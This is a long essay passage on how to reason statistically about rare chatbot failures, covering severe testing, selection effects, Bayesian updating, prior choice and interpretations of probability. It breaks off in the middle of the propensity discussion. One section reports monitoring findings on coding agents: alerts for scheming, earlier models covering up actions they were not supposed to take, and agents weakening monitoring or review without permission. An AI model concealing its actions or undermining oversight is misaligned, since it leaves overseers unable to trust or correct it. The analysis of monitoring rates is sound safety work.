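Critics, like companies, have to meet this requirement. To refute a claimed failure rate of one in a million, a critic must infer that the rate is higher, and that claim needs its own severe test. In *Tour II Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2018), a chapter of her book on statistics, Mayo points out that someone who always concludes that a hypothesis is false will do so even when it is true. A critic who rejects every low failure rate as soon as the system fails does much the same. If a chatbot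 really fails once per million uses, this critic will almost certainly reject the correct rate within ten million uses.

### The two conditions

Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, say that a claim passes a severe test if it meets two conditions:

- The result agrees with the claim.
- If the claim were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed with it less well.

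The probability in the second condition is the severity. Their informal example is a student who scores very high on a hard exam. The score is good evidence that she has mastered the material if a student who hadn't would almost never do so well.

For a count of failures, more failures agree better with "the rate is above r", and fewer agree better with "the rate is at most r". If a test produces k failures in n trials, then

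severity of "above r" = P(fewer than k failures, if the rate is r)

severity of "at most r" = P(more than k failures, if the rate is r)

Both formulas use the rate r itself because it is the hardest case to detect. If a claim were false by a wider margin, a less favourable result would be even more probable. With one failure, the first severity is about e^(−nr) and the second is about 1 − e^(−nr) × (1 + nr).

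Severity resembles the power of a test, but Neyman and Pearson usually calculated power before seeing the data. Suppose a test of a million uses rejects "at most one in a million" after four or more failures. If the true rate is five in a million, the test's power is 73%, whether the tester then sees no failures or three. Mayo and Spanos calculate severity from the actual result, so the severity of "at most five in a million" is 0.99 after no failures but only 0.73 after three.

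They also use the number to judge what the result shows about the particular system, not just how often a rule errs in the long run. Mayo and Cox (2006), in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, compare a test to a set of scales. If several well-calibrated scales show that somebody has gained almost no weight, we believe it because the scales can detect a weight gain in this person, not just because they are rarely wrong in general.

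A severity of 0.99 describes how well a particular test, with a particular result, has probed a claim, so it doesn't mean that the claim is 99% probable.

### One failure in 10,000 uses

Suppose a company claims that its chatbot fails at most once per million uses. A tester plans 10,000 uses and sees one failure. If the rate were one in a million, the tester would have a 99% chance of seeing none, so the claim "the rate is above one in a million" passes with a severity of 0.99. On Mayo's account, the tester has good evidence against the company's claim.

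The claim that the chatbot fails more than once in 100,000 uses has a severity of 0.90, but the claim that it fails more than once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times the rate the company stated, has a severity of only 0.37. Even if the rate were exactly one in 10,000, there would be a 63% chance of at least one failure, so seeing one is poor evidence that the rate is higher than that.

Mayo and Spanos call this type of mistake a fallacy of rejection. The remedy, according to *Mementos from Excursion 4* (2019), a summary of part of Mayo's book, is to report at least two benchmarks when rejecting a hypothesis: a departure from it that the data indicate well and one that they don't. Here, the tester could report that the rate is probably above one in a million but that there is little evidence that it is above one in 10,000. (At a severity of 0.95, the most the tester can say is that the rate is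 above about five in a million.)

A larger sample makes this fallacy easier to commit. If the chatbot fails 125 times in 100 million uses, the tester can again reject "at most one in a million" at the 1% level. The claim that the rate is above two in a million has a severity of practically zero for this sample, but 0.98 for the single failure in 10,000 uses, even though many people would find 125 failures much more damning than one. The large sample shows that the company's figure is slightly too low, while the small one indicates that the true rate is more than double that figure. Mayo and Spanos point out that a result at a given significance level indicates a smaller departure from the hypothesis when the sample is larger.

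The small sample depends more on accurate records, because one mistaken entry would remove all the evidence. Mayo's book advises auditing such a result before relying on it. The auditor checks whether the tester selected the result, whether the calculation's assumptions hold, and then whether the effect is more than an isolated event.

High severity for the claim that the failure rate is higher also doesn't extend to an explanation of why it is higher. If an engineer blames the failure on last month's software update, the 10,000 uses don't test that claim, because the failure could easily have happened without the update. Testing the explanation would require a comparison with the old version.

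### One failure in a million uses

With one failure in a million uses, the tester can't reject the company's claim of "at most one in a million". But if the chatbot's failure rate were just above one in a million, there would be only about a 26% chance of two or more failures, so the test had little chance of exposing the claim as false. The claim's severity is therefore only 0.26. The severity of "at most five in a million" is 0.96, so the tester has good evidence for that weaker claim.

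Mayo and Spanos illustrate the company's mistake, the fallacy of acceptance, with an invented researcher, Ms Rosy. Her test finds no significant increase in an average, and she concludes that any increase is tiny or absent. Her conclusion has a severity of 0.16, because an increase of the size she rules out would produce a result at least as reassuring as hers 84% of the time.

This table gives the severity of several claims after one failure:

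| Rate r | "Above r", 10,000 uses | "At most r", 10,000 uses | "Above r", 1 million uses | "At most r", 1 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.99 | under 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 5 in a million | 0.95 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 10 in a million | 0.90 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | over 0.99 |
| 100 in a million | 0.37 | 0.26 | under 0.01 | over 0.99 |
| 1,000 in a million | under 0.01 | over 0.99 | under 0.01 | over 0.99 |

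After a million uses, neither the claim that the failure rate is above one in a million nor the claim that it is at most one in a million has passed a severe test. The two claims couldn't both have low probabilities, because the probabilities of a claim and its opposite must add up to one. A tester using severity can say that the evidence is too weak to support either claim.

### How selection changes severity

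So far, the tester has chosen one chatbot and a number of uses in advance, but people who report failures often haven't. Mayo writes in *Tour III Auditing* (2018) that computers can now search through so much data that it has become very easy to infer claims nobody has severely tested. In such cases, any assessment of severity has to include the whole search, along with the other results the searcher would have reported had they found them.

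In each row below, someone reports one failure. In the rows with several chatbots, the tester uses each chatbot 10,000 times and reports one that failed.

| How the tester found the failure | Severity of "above one in a million" |
|---|---|
| One chatbot, 10,000 uses planned in advance | 0.99 |
| One chatbot, stopping at the first failure, on use 10,000 | 0.99 |
| Search of 20 chatbots | 0.82 |
| Search of 100 chatbots | 0.37 |
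| Search of 1,000 chatbots | 0.00005 |
| One failure picked from a billion uses | practically zero |

Stopping at the first failure makes no difference here. A result less favourable to the claim that the rate is above one in a million would be a first failure after use 10,000. That requires 10,000 successes in a row, so it has the same probability as no failures in 10,000 planned uses. But the tester has to report the number of uses, because anyone who tests until something fails will eventually see a failure at any rate above zero. A failure reported without that number shows almost nothing about the rate.

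Stopping at the first failure affects the severity of an upper bound. If that failure comes on the millionth use, the severity of "at most one in a million" is 0.63, compared with 0.26 for a tester who planned a million uses and saw one failure. The tester who stops can never see two failures, so a less favourable result would be an earlier first failure, which has a 63% chance at a rate of one in a million. The likelihood ratio is the same for both testers, but Mayo treats them differently because the plan changes what the test could reveal.

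Searching many chatbots for a failure weakens the test much more. Even if every chatbot has a failure rate of one in a million, a search of 1,000 chatbots is practically certain to find at least one that fails, and will find about ten on average. Mayo and Cox give a similar example of an investigator who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and reports only the most striking result. If there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

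Reporting only the striking case has the same effect when all the uses are of one chatbot. If the chatbot fails once in a million uses on average, the chance of having no failure to post after a billion uses is about 1 in 10^434. The posted failure still supports the far weaker claim that the failure rate is above one in 100 billion. At exactly that rate, there would be a 99% chance of no failure in a billion uses, so the claim passes with a severity of 0.99.

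A search can also leave the evidence intact, or even strengthen it. Mayo and Cox describe police who compare DNA from a crime with a database, one person at a time, until they find a match. The police know somebody left the DNA, and the comparison hardly ever gives a false match, so each person they rule out slightly strengthens the case against the person who does match. Similarly, if a company knows that one of its 1,000 chatbots revealed a certain customer's address, an engineer can search the chatbots' logs for the message. Finding it in one log is good evidence that this chatbot revealed the address, however many logs the engineer searched first, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot has a high failure rate.

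Choosing a claim after seeing the data isn't always a problem either. Mayo's example is a confidence interval, which researchers calculate from the same data that support it. A tester could decide to report the highest r for which "above r" has a severity of 0.95. That r depends on the result, but the report will be wrong at most 5% of the time, whatever the true rate. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) develops a more general method with this property. If the statistical model is correct, the chance of giving strong support to even one false hypothesis stays within a chosen limit, however the analyst picks the hypotheses.

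The hardest question about a search is which claim it tests. A tester who ranks 1,000 chatbots will always find one with the worst record, but that record can still be strong evidence that the chatbot's failure rate is above one in a million. If it failed twice in 10,000 uses, the severity for that claim is 0.95 even after allowing for the search, and with three failures it is 0.9998. With a single failure, the severity depends on whether the tester asks how often such a search would find a failing chatbot or how often this particular chatbot would fail. Mayo's two conditions don't settle which question to ask. Mayo and Cox say that the investigator must identify the relevant series of repetitions by considering the problem at hand, which leaves room for disagreement.

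### Exact failure rates

In *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses*, Genin decides against equating falsifiability with severe testability. His example is the hypothesis that a coin is precisely fair, which he regards as a model case of a falsifiable hypothesis. It can't pass a severe test, because whatever sequence of tosses we see, a very slightly biased coin could have produced one that fits the hypothesis equally well.

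The claim that a chatbot fails on exactly one use in a million can't pass a severe test, because the chatbot's record would look practically the same if the rate were 1.0001 in a million. But a record can still refute the exact rate. If the chatbot fails 2,000 times in a billion uses, the claim that its rate is above one in a million passes with a severity of almost 1.

Mayo and Spanos also suggest that when a test doesn't reject an exact hypothesis, the tester shouldn't count this as support for the hypothesis itself, but may have support for the claim that the truth is within a certain distance of it. After 1,000 failures in a billion uses, the claims that the failure rate is above 0.9 in a million and that it is at most 1.1 in a million both have severities above 0.99. For most purposes, knowing this range is as good as knowing the exact rate. Genin's point is therefore a good reason to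 keep severe testability separate from falsifiability, but it only slightly weakens Mayo's account of failure rates, especially since most claims about them are upper bounds.

### Severity and belief

Bayesians, who use evidence to update the probability of a hypothesis, object that severity doesn't account for how plausible the claim was to begin with. Suppose 99.99% of chatbots have a failure rate of exactly one in a million, and the other 0.01% have a rate of one in 10,000. A tester picks one at random and sees one failure in 10,000 uses. The claim that its failure rate is above one in a million has a severity of 0.99. But about 99.6% of the chatbots that would produce this record have the lower rate, because chatbots with the higher rate are so rare.

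Some critics want Mayo to use such frequencies. According to a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she replies that they commit the "fallacy of instantiating probabilities", which means treating the share of a group that has some property as the probability that a particular member has it. On her view, the rarity of bad chatbots is a fact about the market and doesn't test this one. That fairly describes what severity measures, but a buyer who knows the figures should still take them into account.

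The reviewer thinks Mayo neglects Royall's distinction between evidence and belief, and so wrongly groups Royall's followers with Bayesians. The distinction would help her answer the Bayesian objection.

The reviewer also objects to Mayo's idea of building a large theory from severe tests of its parts. A combined claim can't be more probable than any of its parts, so a theory should seemingly become less secure as it gains parts. For example, a manufacturer might test 20 components for 3 million uses each, see no failures, and claim that every component fails at most once per million uses. The claim about each component has a severity of 0.95. If those severities were independent probabilities, the probability of the whole claim would be 36%.

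By Mayo and Spanos's definition, however, the severity of the whole claim is still 0.95. If the claim is false, at least one component exceeds its limit, and the chance of seeing a failure somewhere is then at least 95%. This answers the objection by showing that severity doesn't follow the rules of probability. It also shows why someone deciding whether to trust the whole machine may want a probability as well.

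### Preregistration and the tests nobody reports

Because severity depends on results that a tester may not have reported, many researchers recommend preregistration, publishing a study's plan before carrying it out. Readers can then see whether the tester tried 20 chatbots and mentioned only one. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, accepts that a well-specified plan can help readers judge severity in Mayo's sense, but argues that it doesn't help them judge severity in Popper's sense.

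Popper measures a test's severity by dividing the probability of the evidence given both the hypothesis and background knowledge by its probability given background knowledge alone. If the first probability is 37% and the second is 1%, the severity is 37. The number is the same whether the tester examined one chatbot or searched 1,000. Popper also required a sincere attempt to refute the hypothesis, but Rubin says other scientists can judge whether the attempt was sincere from public information. They can ask whether the result was unexpected and whether an accepted rival theory predicted something different.

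Mayo replies that people who pick out favourable results aren't sincerely trying to find flaws. Leaving this to critics is also risky if they can't see the results the tester left out.

Rubin's disagreement with Mayo is clearest in an example where a researcher runs three tests, each at the 5% level, and reports only the one that gave a significant result. On Mayo's account, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14%, so the minimum severity falls from 0.95 to 0.86. Rubin argues that if the researcher draws a conclusion only about the hypothesis behind that result, the other two tests are irrelevant and the error rate is still 5%.

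Both figures are correct. If three chatbots all meet their claims, each has at most a 5% chance of failing its own test, but the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 14%. Mayo's 14% figure is more useful to someone who hears about one failed test without knowing about the other two, because that person needs to know how likely such news would be if nothing were wrong.

Rubin's criticism of flexible plans is harder to answer. Many supporters of preregistration allow researchers to depart from the plan for good reasons, such as finding that the data violate an assumption. Rubin points out that if the researchers repeated the study many times, different samples would prompt different departures. Because nobody knows how many there would be, the error rate and the severity can't be calculated. Some supporters have proposed writing the plan as computer code that analyses the data automatically.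 For a test of a chatbot, such code could fix the number of uses, the definition of a failure and the rule for stopping, leaving the tester much less room to improvise after the first failure.

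## Bayesian updating on one failure when the number of trials is unknown

Someone deciding whether to keep using a chatbot after it fails wants to know how probable the company's claim is now. Unlike significance tests and severity, Bayes' rule gives that probability, but only if the person first states how probable the claim was before the failure.

### Updating from 99%

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A reader who gives a claim a 99% probability and its only rival 1% has odds of 99 to 1 for the claim. Bayes' rule turns these prior odds into posterior odds, the odds after taking the evidence into account:

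posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Here the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under the claim divided by its probability under the rival.

Suppose a reader puts the odds at 99 to 1 that the chatbot fails once per million uses, as claimed, rather than once per 10,000, the only rival rate considered. If the chatbot fails on the first use, that failure is 100 times as probable under the rival rate, so the odds become 99 to 100 and the claim's probability drops to about 50%. If it fails once in 10,000 uses, the evidence favours the rival rate by only about 37 to 1, so the odds become 99 to 37 and the claim's probability drops to about 73%.

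The answer depends heavily on where the reader starts:

| Claim's probability before | After a failure on the first use | After one failure in 10,000 uses | After one failure in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 3% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 8% | 19% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 50% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 96% | over 99.9% |

Two people can therefore see the same early failure and reasonably disagree about the company's figure. They nearly agree by 100,000 uses, because a chatbot that failed once per 10,000 uses should have failed about ten times by then.

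In practice, a reader would consider more than two rates but use the same method. The reader would multiply each rate's prior probability by the probability of the evidence at that rate, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

### One failure in an unknown number of uses

These updates all require the number of uses, which a reader who sees one reported failure usually doesn't know. The reader can treat that number as uncertain, like the failure rate. Suppose the number of uses is equally likely to be 10,000 or a million, whatever the failure rate. The probability of the evidence at each failure rate is then the average of its probabilities in the two cases.

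| Uses | Exactly one failure, claimed rate | Exactly one failure, rival rate | At least one failure, claimed rate | At least one failure, rival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.368 | 0.010 | 0.632 |
| 1 million | 0.368 | practically 0 | 0.632 | practically 1 |
| Average | 0.189 | 0.184 | 0.321 | 0.816 |

If the reader knows that there was exactly one failure, the averages are almost equal, and the 99% rises only very slightly. One would expect a single failure from a good chatbot after a million uses or from a bad one after 10,000, and the reader can't tell which happened.

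The failure is also evidence about the number of uses. Someone who was 99% sure of the claim should now be about 96% sure that there were a million uses, since a good chatbot would probably not have failed in 10,000. The other 4% is the chance that there were only 10,000 uses, in which case the claim has the 73% probability from before.

The near-tie doesn't depend on choosing 10,000 and a million. Suppose the number of uses could be anything from one to a billion, with each power of ten equally likely. The chance of exactly one failure is then about 4.8% at either rate, because each rate has a range of uses in which a single failure is likely, and the two ranges are equally wide in powers of ten. So a reader who has no idea how many times a system was used learns practically nothing about the rate from hearing that it failed exactly once.

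But a reader who sees one report rarely knows that there were no other failures. If the reader knows only that there was at least one, the evidence is about 2.5 times as probable under the rival, and the probability of the claim falls from 99% to about 97.5%. This differs from the result for exactly one failure because a bad chatbot with a million uses would have failed about 100 times, which is consistent with "at least one" but not with "exactly one".

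### How the report reached the reader

A report of a failure is evidence about the failure rate only to the extent that the reader was more likely to receive it at one rate than at another. A chatbot used a billion times will fail about 1,000 times at the claimed rate and 100,000 times at the rival rate, so at least one failure is practically certain either way. If the reader would have heard of a failure whenever at least one occurred, hearing of one leaves the probability that the claim is true at 99%.

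Most failures never become public, though, and fewer still reach any particular reader. If each failure has the same small chance of doing so, the results look like this:

| Share of failures that reach the reader | Chance of seeing any, claimed rate | Chance of seeing any, rival rate | Claim's probability after seeing one or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | practically 100% | practically 100% | 99% |
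| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | practically 100% | 98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 63% | 61% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 1% | 50% |

A report is stronger evidence when nearly all failures stay hidden. In the last row, the reader had little chance of hearing about a failure at either rate, but that chance was 100 times as high at the rival rate, so the report is as informative as a failure on the reader's own first use. Someone who hears about a failure from a friend who was just using the chatbot for work is roughly in this position, while someone who follows an account that collects chatbot failures is closer to the top row.

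The table assumes that the share of failures people hear about doesn't depend on the failure rate. But people may be more likely to post a failure when failures are unusual. If users of a reliable chatbot were 100 times as likely to post each failure as users of an unreliable one, the expected number of posts would be the same at both rates, and seeing one post would not be evidence for either rate over the other.

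Hearing of no failures is also evidence. In the example with 10,000 or a million uses, a reader who would have heard of any failure and hears of none should raise their confidence in the claim from 99% to about 99.7%. Anyone who lowers their confidence with every report but never raises it when there are none will become too pessimistic. So will anyone who counts five copies of one screenshot as five failures.

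### Rates that developers publish

Developers can replace much of this guesswork, because they know how often people use their systems and can search the records for other failures. Some now publish rates of rare misbehaviour.

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its employees use. IT Brief Australia reported in 2026 that the company had checked tens of millions of trajectories, or records of an agent at work, over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. Even if OpenAI checked only ten million trajectories, about one in 10,000 triggered a moderate alert, and the rule of three would put the rate of top-level alerts below about 0.3 per million with 95% confidence.

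The *Claude Mythos Preview system card* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a lower figure for a narrower behaviour. Earlier versions of the model had sometimes covered up actions they weren't supposed to take, and Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool. Since Anthropic found some cases, it must have searched more than a million transcripts. If a user now posted a transcript of such a cover-up, a reader who trusted the figure would have little reason to revise it.

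Published rates like these count only the failures that a monitor detects, so independent reports of failures help check how many the monitor misses. OpenAI says its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. If it had missed half of them, a reasonable first guess would be that the true number of incidents was about twice the published number.

The number of trials behind a rate also matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the new model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That many tasks is enough to compare two models on fairly common behaviour, but if some kind of failure never occurred in 54,000 tasks, the 95% upper limit on its rate would still be about one in 18,000.

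A reader also needs a failure rate from the same kind of use as the observed failure. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports how often agents weakened monitoring or review without permission. Severe cases appeared in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from one collection and 0.0% of 3,671 from another. Someone who applied the second rate to a failure from the first collection would be far too surprised by it.

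### When the argument for the rate may be wrong

Some claimed rates are too low for anyone to check by counting, so they rest on an argument, such as a calculation from the system's design. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such an argument gives only the probability of a disaster if the argument itself is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

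P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument is seriously flawed and, if it is flawed, one chance in 1,000 that the catastrophe will happen. Multiplying these gives one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, so nearly all of the total risk comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would be about 1,000 times more likely to be flawed than sound.

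Ord and colleagues thought one in 1,000 was, if anything, too generous to the report. They cited an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though they know lives depend on getting them right.

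Errors can also come from the theory behind a calculation or from the model, the simplified description that the theory is applied to. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction of one form of lithium. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.

Their main example was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One study had put the risk from a collider in New York State, the RHIC, at less than two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

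The study had relied on the survival of planets and stars under natural bombardment by high-energy particles. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in this argument after the collider had been running for five years. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival would look the same to them even if most planets had perished. This is an extreme form of selective reporting. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

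*Probing the Improbable* answers several objections:

- **Doubt about an argument could lower the probability as well as raise it.** That is true in general, but when the stated probability is close to zero, almost any other value is higher.
- **Every argument might be flawed, so the problem never goes away.** Independent arguments for the same conclusion reduce it, because all of them would have to be wrong.
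- **The paper itself might be wrong.** Even a reader who gives its reasoning only a 10% chance of being right should raise one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

The paper accepts that some tiny probabilities are reliable, since nobody could run a lottery otherwise. Its weak point is the probability of disaster if the argument fails. The paper admits that people have very little idea what value to give this probability, and its figure of one in 1,000 is only an illustration. Still, the general warning has been influential. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses it to question how courts should treat a physicist's remark that the chance of a black-hole disaster at CERN's collider was below 10^−40, which is far smaller than the chance of error in any human argument.

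The same reasoning applies to the chatbot. Take the 99% as the reader's confidence in the company's argument, and suppose the chatbot will fail once per 10,000 uses if the argument is wrong. The lower the rate that the company claims, the more a failure on the first use damages the argument:

| Claimed rate | Confidence in the argument after the failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |
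| 1 in 10 million | 9% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% |

A company that claims one in a billion when it could have claimed one in 100,000 therefore risks its credibility. A second, independent argument would protect it. If each argument had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both were wrong would be only 1 in 10,000, and the one-in-a-million claim would still be about 99% likely to be true after a failure on the first use. However, two arguments from the same company may well share a mistake.

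This reasoning doesn't apply to a failure picked out of a billion uses, because we would expect failures there even if the argument for a rate of one in a million is sound.

A failure can also discredit the argument for a low failure rate while giving little evidence about the rate. For example, one leaked address has this effect if a company has claimed that leaks are impossible. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, distinguish undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for a conclusion, from rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the conclusion is false.

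### How much the prior matters after one failure

So far the reader has simply chosen a prior. An assessor who has to approve a system needs to justify one, and with few failures the choice can decide the result. Consider three priors that statisticians use when they don't want to favour any particular rate. The uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the Jeffreys prior gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, and a logarithmic prior treats every power of ten as equally likely. Each gives a different probability that the true rate is at most one in a million:

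| Prior | After 1 failure in 1 million uses | After 100 failures in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 26% | 47% |
| Jeffreys | 43% | 49% |
| Logarithmic | 63% | 51% |

Both records have the same share of failures, but a hundred failures narrow the rate so much that the choice of prior hardly matters. One failure is compatible with rates more than a hundred times apart, and the prior determines how the probability is divided among them.

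The uniform prior is very pessimistic about a claim like this, despite seeming neutral, because it gives "at most one in a million" a probability of one in a million before any testing. Zhao and colleagues warn that assessors often choose a prior for mathematical convenience. When there are few or no failures, the unjustified assumptions in such a prior can lead to what they call "dangerously unsound reasoning".

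### Conservative Bayesian inference

An alternative is conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can support, such as "I am 90% sure that the developers have met their safety target". Many priors fit that statement, so the assessor finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion after the test results and reports that conclusion.

Researchers first developed the method for systems such as nuclear protection software, where the tests had to be free of failures. Zhao and colleagues extended it to records that contain failures, using driverless cars as their example. In 2013, human drivers in the US had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. The assessor assumes only that there is a 90% chance that a car meets a target of one-hundredth of that rate, and that its rate is certainly no lower than one fatal accident per million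 billion miles.

To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, this assessor needs 69 million miles without a death. The least favourable prior puts the 90% probability exactly at the target rate and the other 10% just above the human rate, because these are the two rates that miles without a death do least to distinguish.

One death changes the least favourable prior, which now puts the 90% at the lowest rate allowed, one in a million billion. A car that safe would almost certainly not have killed anyone, so the death counts almost entirely in favour of the other 10%. If the death happened just after the 69 million miles, the worst-case confidence would fall from 95% to about one in 600,000. Returning to 95% would take about 1.5 billion more miles without a death.

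An assessor with a uniform prior would react much less. That assessor needs 275 million miles to reach 95% confidence. A death at that point lowers the confidence to 80%, and another 160 million miles restore it.

Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on two records, again for 95% confidence:

| Record and claim | Uniform prior | Conservative inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 death, at most one per 243 million miles | 1.15 billion miles | 3.88 billion miles |
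| 43 deaths, at most one per 115 million miles | 6.4 billion miles | 78.9 billion miles |

They defend the larger numbers as being in the interest of public safety, because the method makes no hidden optimistic assumptions. But the numbers depend heavily on the lowest rate that the assessor allows. Applying their theorem with other limits gives these distances for showing that the car is as safe as a human driver:

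| Lowest possible rate per mile | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−12 | 69 million | 0.9 billion |
| 10^−15 | 69 million | 1.6 billion |
| 10^−18 | 69 million | 2.2 billion |

Nobody can measure which of these limits is right. The choice doesn't matter if there have been no deaths, but after one death it changes the answer by more than a billion miles. If the assessor allows a rate of exactly zero, the worst-case confidence after a death is zero, and no number of miles can raise it. Strangely, an assessor who believes the car might be perfect therefore ends up with less confidence than one who is sure it isn't.

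Salako and Muhammad found a similar result for software that acts only on demand. If the assessor states only how likely the failure rate is to be above or below a single value, one failure reduces the worst-case probability of future success to zero, however many successes there are. They argue that this is not too cautious, because it shows what a critic could still maintain when the assessor has justified so little. To get a more useful answer, the assessor has to state more than this and support it with evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

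That defence is fair if one reads the result as a limit on what the stated beliefs can prove. It would be a mistake to read it as the assessor's own opinion, because hardly anyone would think, after one death in 69 million miles, that the car had only a 1 in 600,000 chance of being as safe as a human driver.

Observing more failures reduces the dependence on the prior less than one might expect. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the conservative assessor needs about ten times as many demands as an assessor with a uniform prior when there are no failures, and about five times as many when there are nine. The stated beliefs allow such a wide range of priors that the worst case remains far from the uniform one.

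They also stress that no prior is conservative in every situation, because the worst case depends on the question and on what the tests showed. Suppose a death occurred and the driverless-car assessor kept using the prior that is least favourable for a record without deaths. The confidence would come out at 16% instead of one in 600,000, so a prior chosen for caution would make the assessor far too optimistic.

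Developers usually try to fix the fault behind a failure. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the old record, including the failure, and assume the repair changed nothing than to restart the test from zero. In the example with 46 future demands, an assessor with a uniform prior who keeps a failure on demand 1,000 in the record needs another 8,229 failure-free demands, compared with 4,602 for a fresh test.

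## What the probability of a language model's failure refers to

When an assessor is 95% confident in the claim "this chatbot fails once in a million uses", the 95% describes the assessor's beliefs, while the failure rate describes the chatbot. Philosophers disagree about what such a rate refers to. Some identify it with a frequency and others with a propensity, and the two views differ on whether one particular failure had a probability at all.

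### Failure rates as frequencies

On the simplest view, a failure rate is the share of actual uses that end in failure. Suppose a company retires its chatbot after 500,000 uses, one of which failed. The rate was then two in a million, so a claim of "at most one in a million" was false. On this view, one failure refutes that claim for any system used fewer than a million times in its lifetime.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* calls this view finite frequentism and explains its problems. A fair coin can land heads nine times out of ten, so a frequency can be a misleading measurement of a probability, just as a thermometer can give a misleading temperature. Finite frequentism rules out such errors because it equates the probability with the observed frequency. It also implies that every coin tossed an odd number of times is biased, and that a chatbot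 nobody has used yet has no failure rate.

The mathematician Richard von Mises avoided these results by defining probability with imaginary endless sequences of trials, which he called collectives. A collective meets two conditions:

- The share of each result approaches a limit, which is its probability.
- The limit stays the same if someone picks out an endless series of trials by a rule that doesn't depend on the results of those trials or later ones.

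The second condition excludes patterns. If a chatbot failed on every millionth use, the limit would be one in a million, but somebody could select uses 1,000,000, 2,000,000 and so on, and find only failures.

For von Mises, "this chatbot fails once in a million uses" means that the share of failures would approach one in a million if the uses continued forever. On his view, one particular failure has no probability. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to a single person, "has no meaning at all for us".

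Critics reply that this ignores the problem of the single case. A user whose chatbot has just failed may well want to know how likely that was. The encyclopedia adds that, by von Mises's standard, the phrase has no meaning for a billion people either, because a billion is still finite.

A frequentist can answer the user by distinguishing how often messages fail from how confident the user should be that the next one will fail. If the user knows only that one message in a million fails, that confidence should be one in a million, even if the next message has no probability of its own. But this answer works only if the user knows which frequency to use.

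### The choice of reference class

A reference class is the group of cases in which someone measures a frequency. Suppose a chatbot fails on one in a million messages overall, one in 50,000 messages about medicine, and one in 2,000 Welsh messages about medicine. A user asks in Welsh about a drug dose and gets a dangerous answer. The message belongs to all three classes, so the user and the company can quote different failure rates for it and both be correct.

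Using the narrowest class does not solve the problem, because a narrow enough class contains only this one message and has a failure frequency of 100%. *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* (Hájek, 2023) describes the intuitive answer of letting all the relevant evidence determine the class. However, it is unclear how to decide which evidence is relevant without already using probabilities.

This is a serious objection to using frequencies to explain the probability of a single case, but it barely weakens a claim about a whole class. The claim "at most one in a million of all messages sent to this chatbot in 2026" specifies its class, and the Welsh speaker's failure doesn't make that class the wrong one. The company would be mistaken only if it told the Welsh speaker that their own risk was one in a million.

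### Failure rates as propensities

Popper used the frequency interpretation in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. In the 1950s he replaced it with propensities to make sense of statements about single events in quantum physics, such as "the probability that this radium atom decays in 1600 years is 1/2". He set out propensities at length in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, which he didn't publish until 1983.

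Popper attributed a propensity, or tendency to produce a certain result, to the whole physical set-up. On this view, the probability of a six belongs to the die and the way someone throws it, and a chatbot's failure rate would belong to the model together with its settings, its hidden instructions and the people who use it. That set-up would have its failure rate even before anyone had used the chatbot.

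In *Varieties of propensity* (2000), Gillies divided propensity theories into two kinds and argued for the first:

- **Long-run theories.** Repeatable conditions tend to produce certain frequencies in a long series of repetitions. A claimed rate of one in a million means that the chatbot has a strong tendency to fail about once per million uses over many millions of uses. One particular failure has no propensity of its own.
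- **Single-case theories.** The conditions on one occasion tend to produce a particular result on that occasion. The chatbot has a very weak tendency to fail on each use, and one in a million measures how weak it is.

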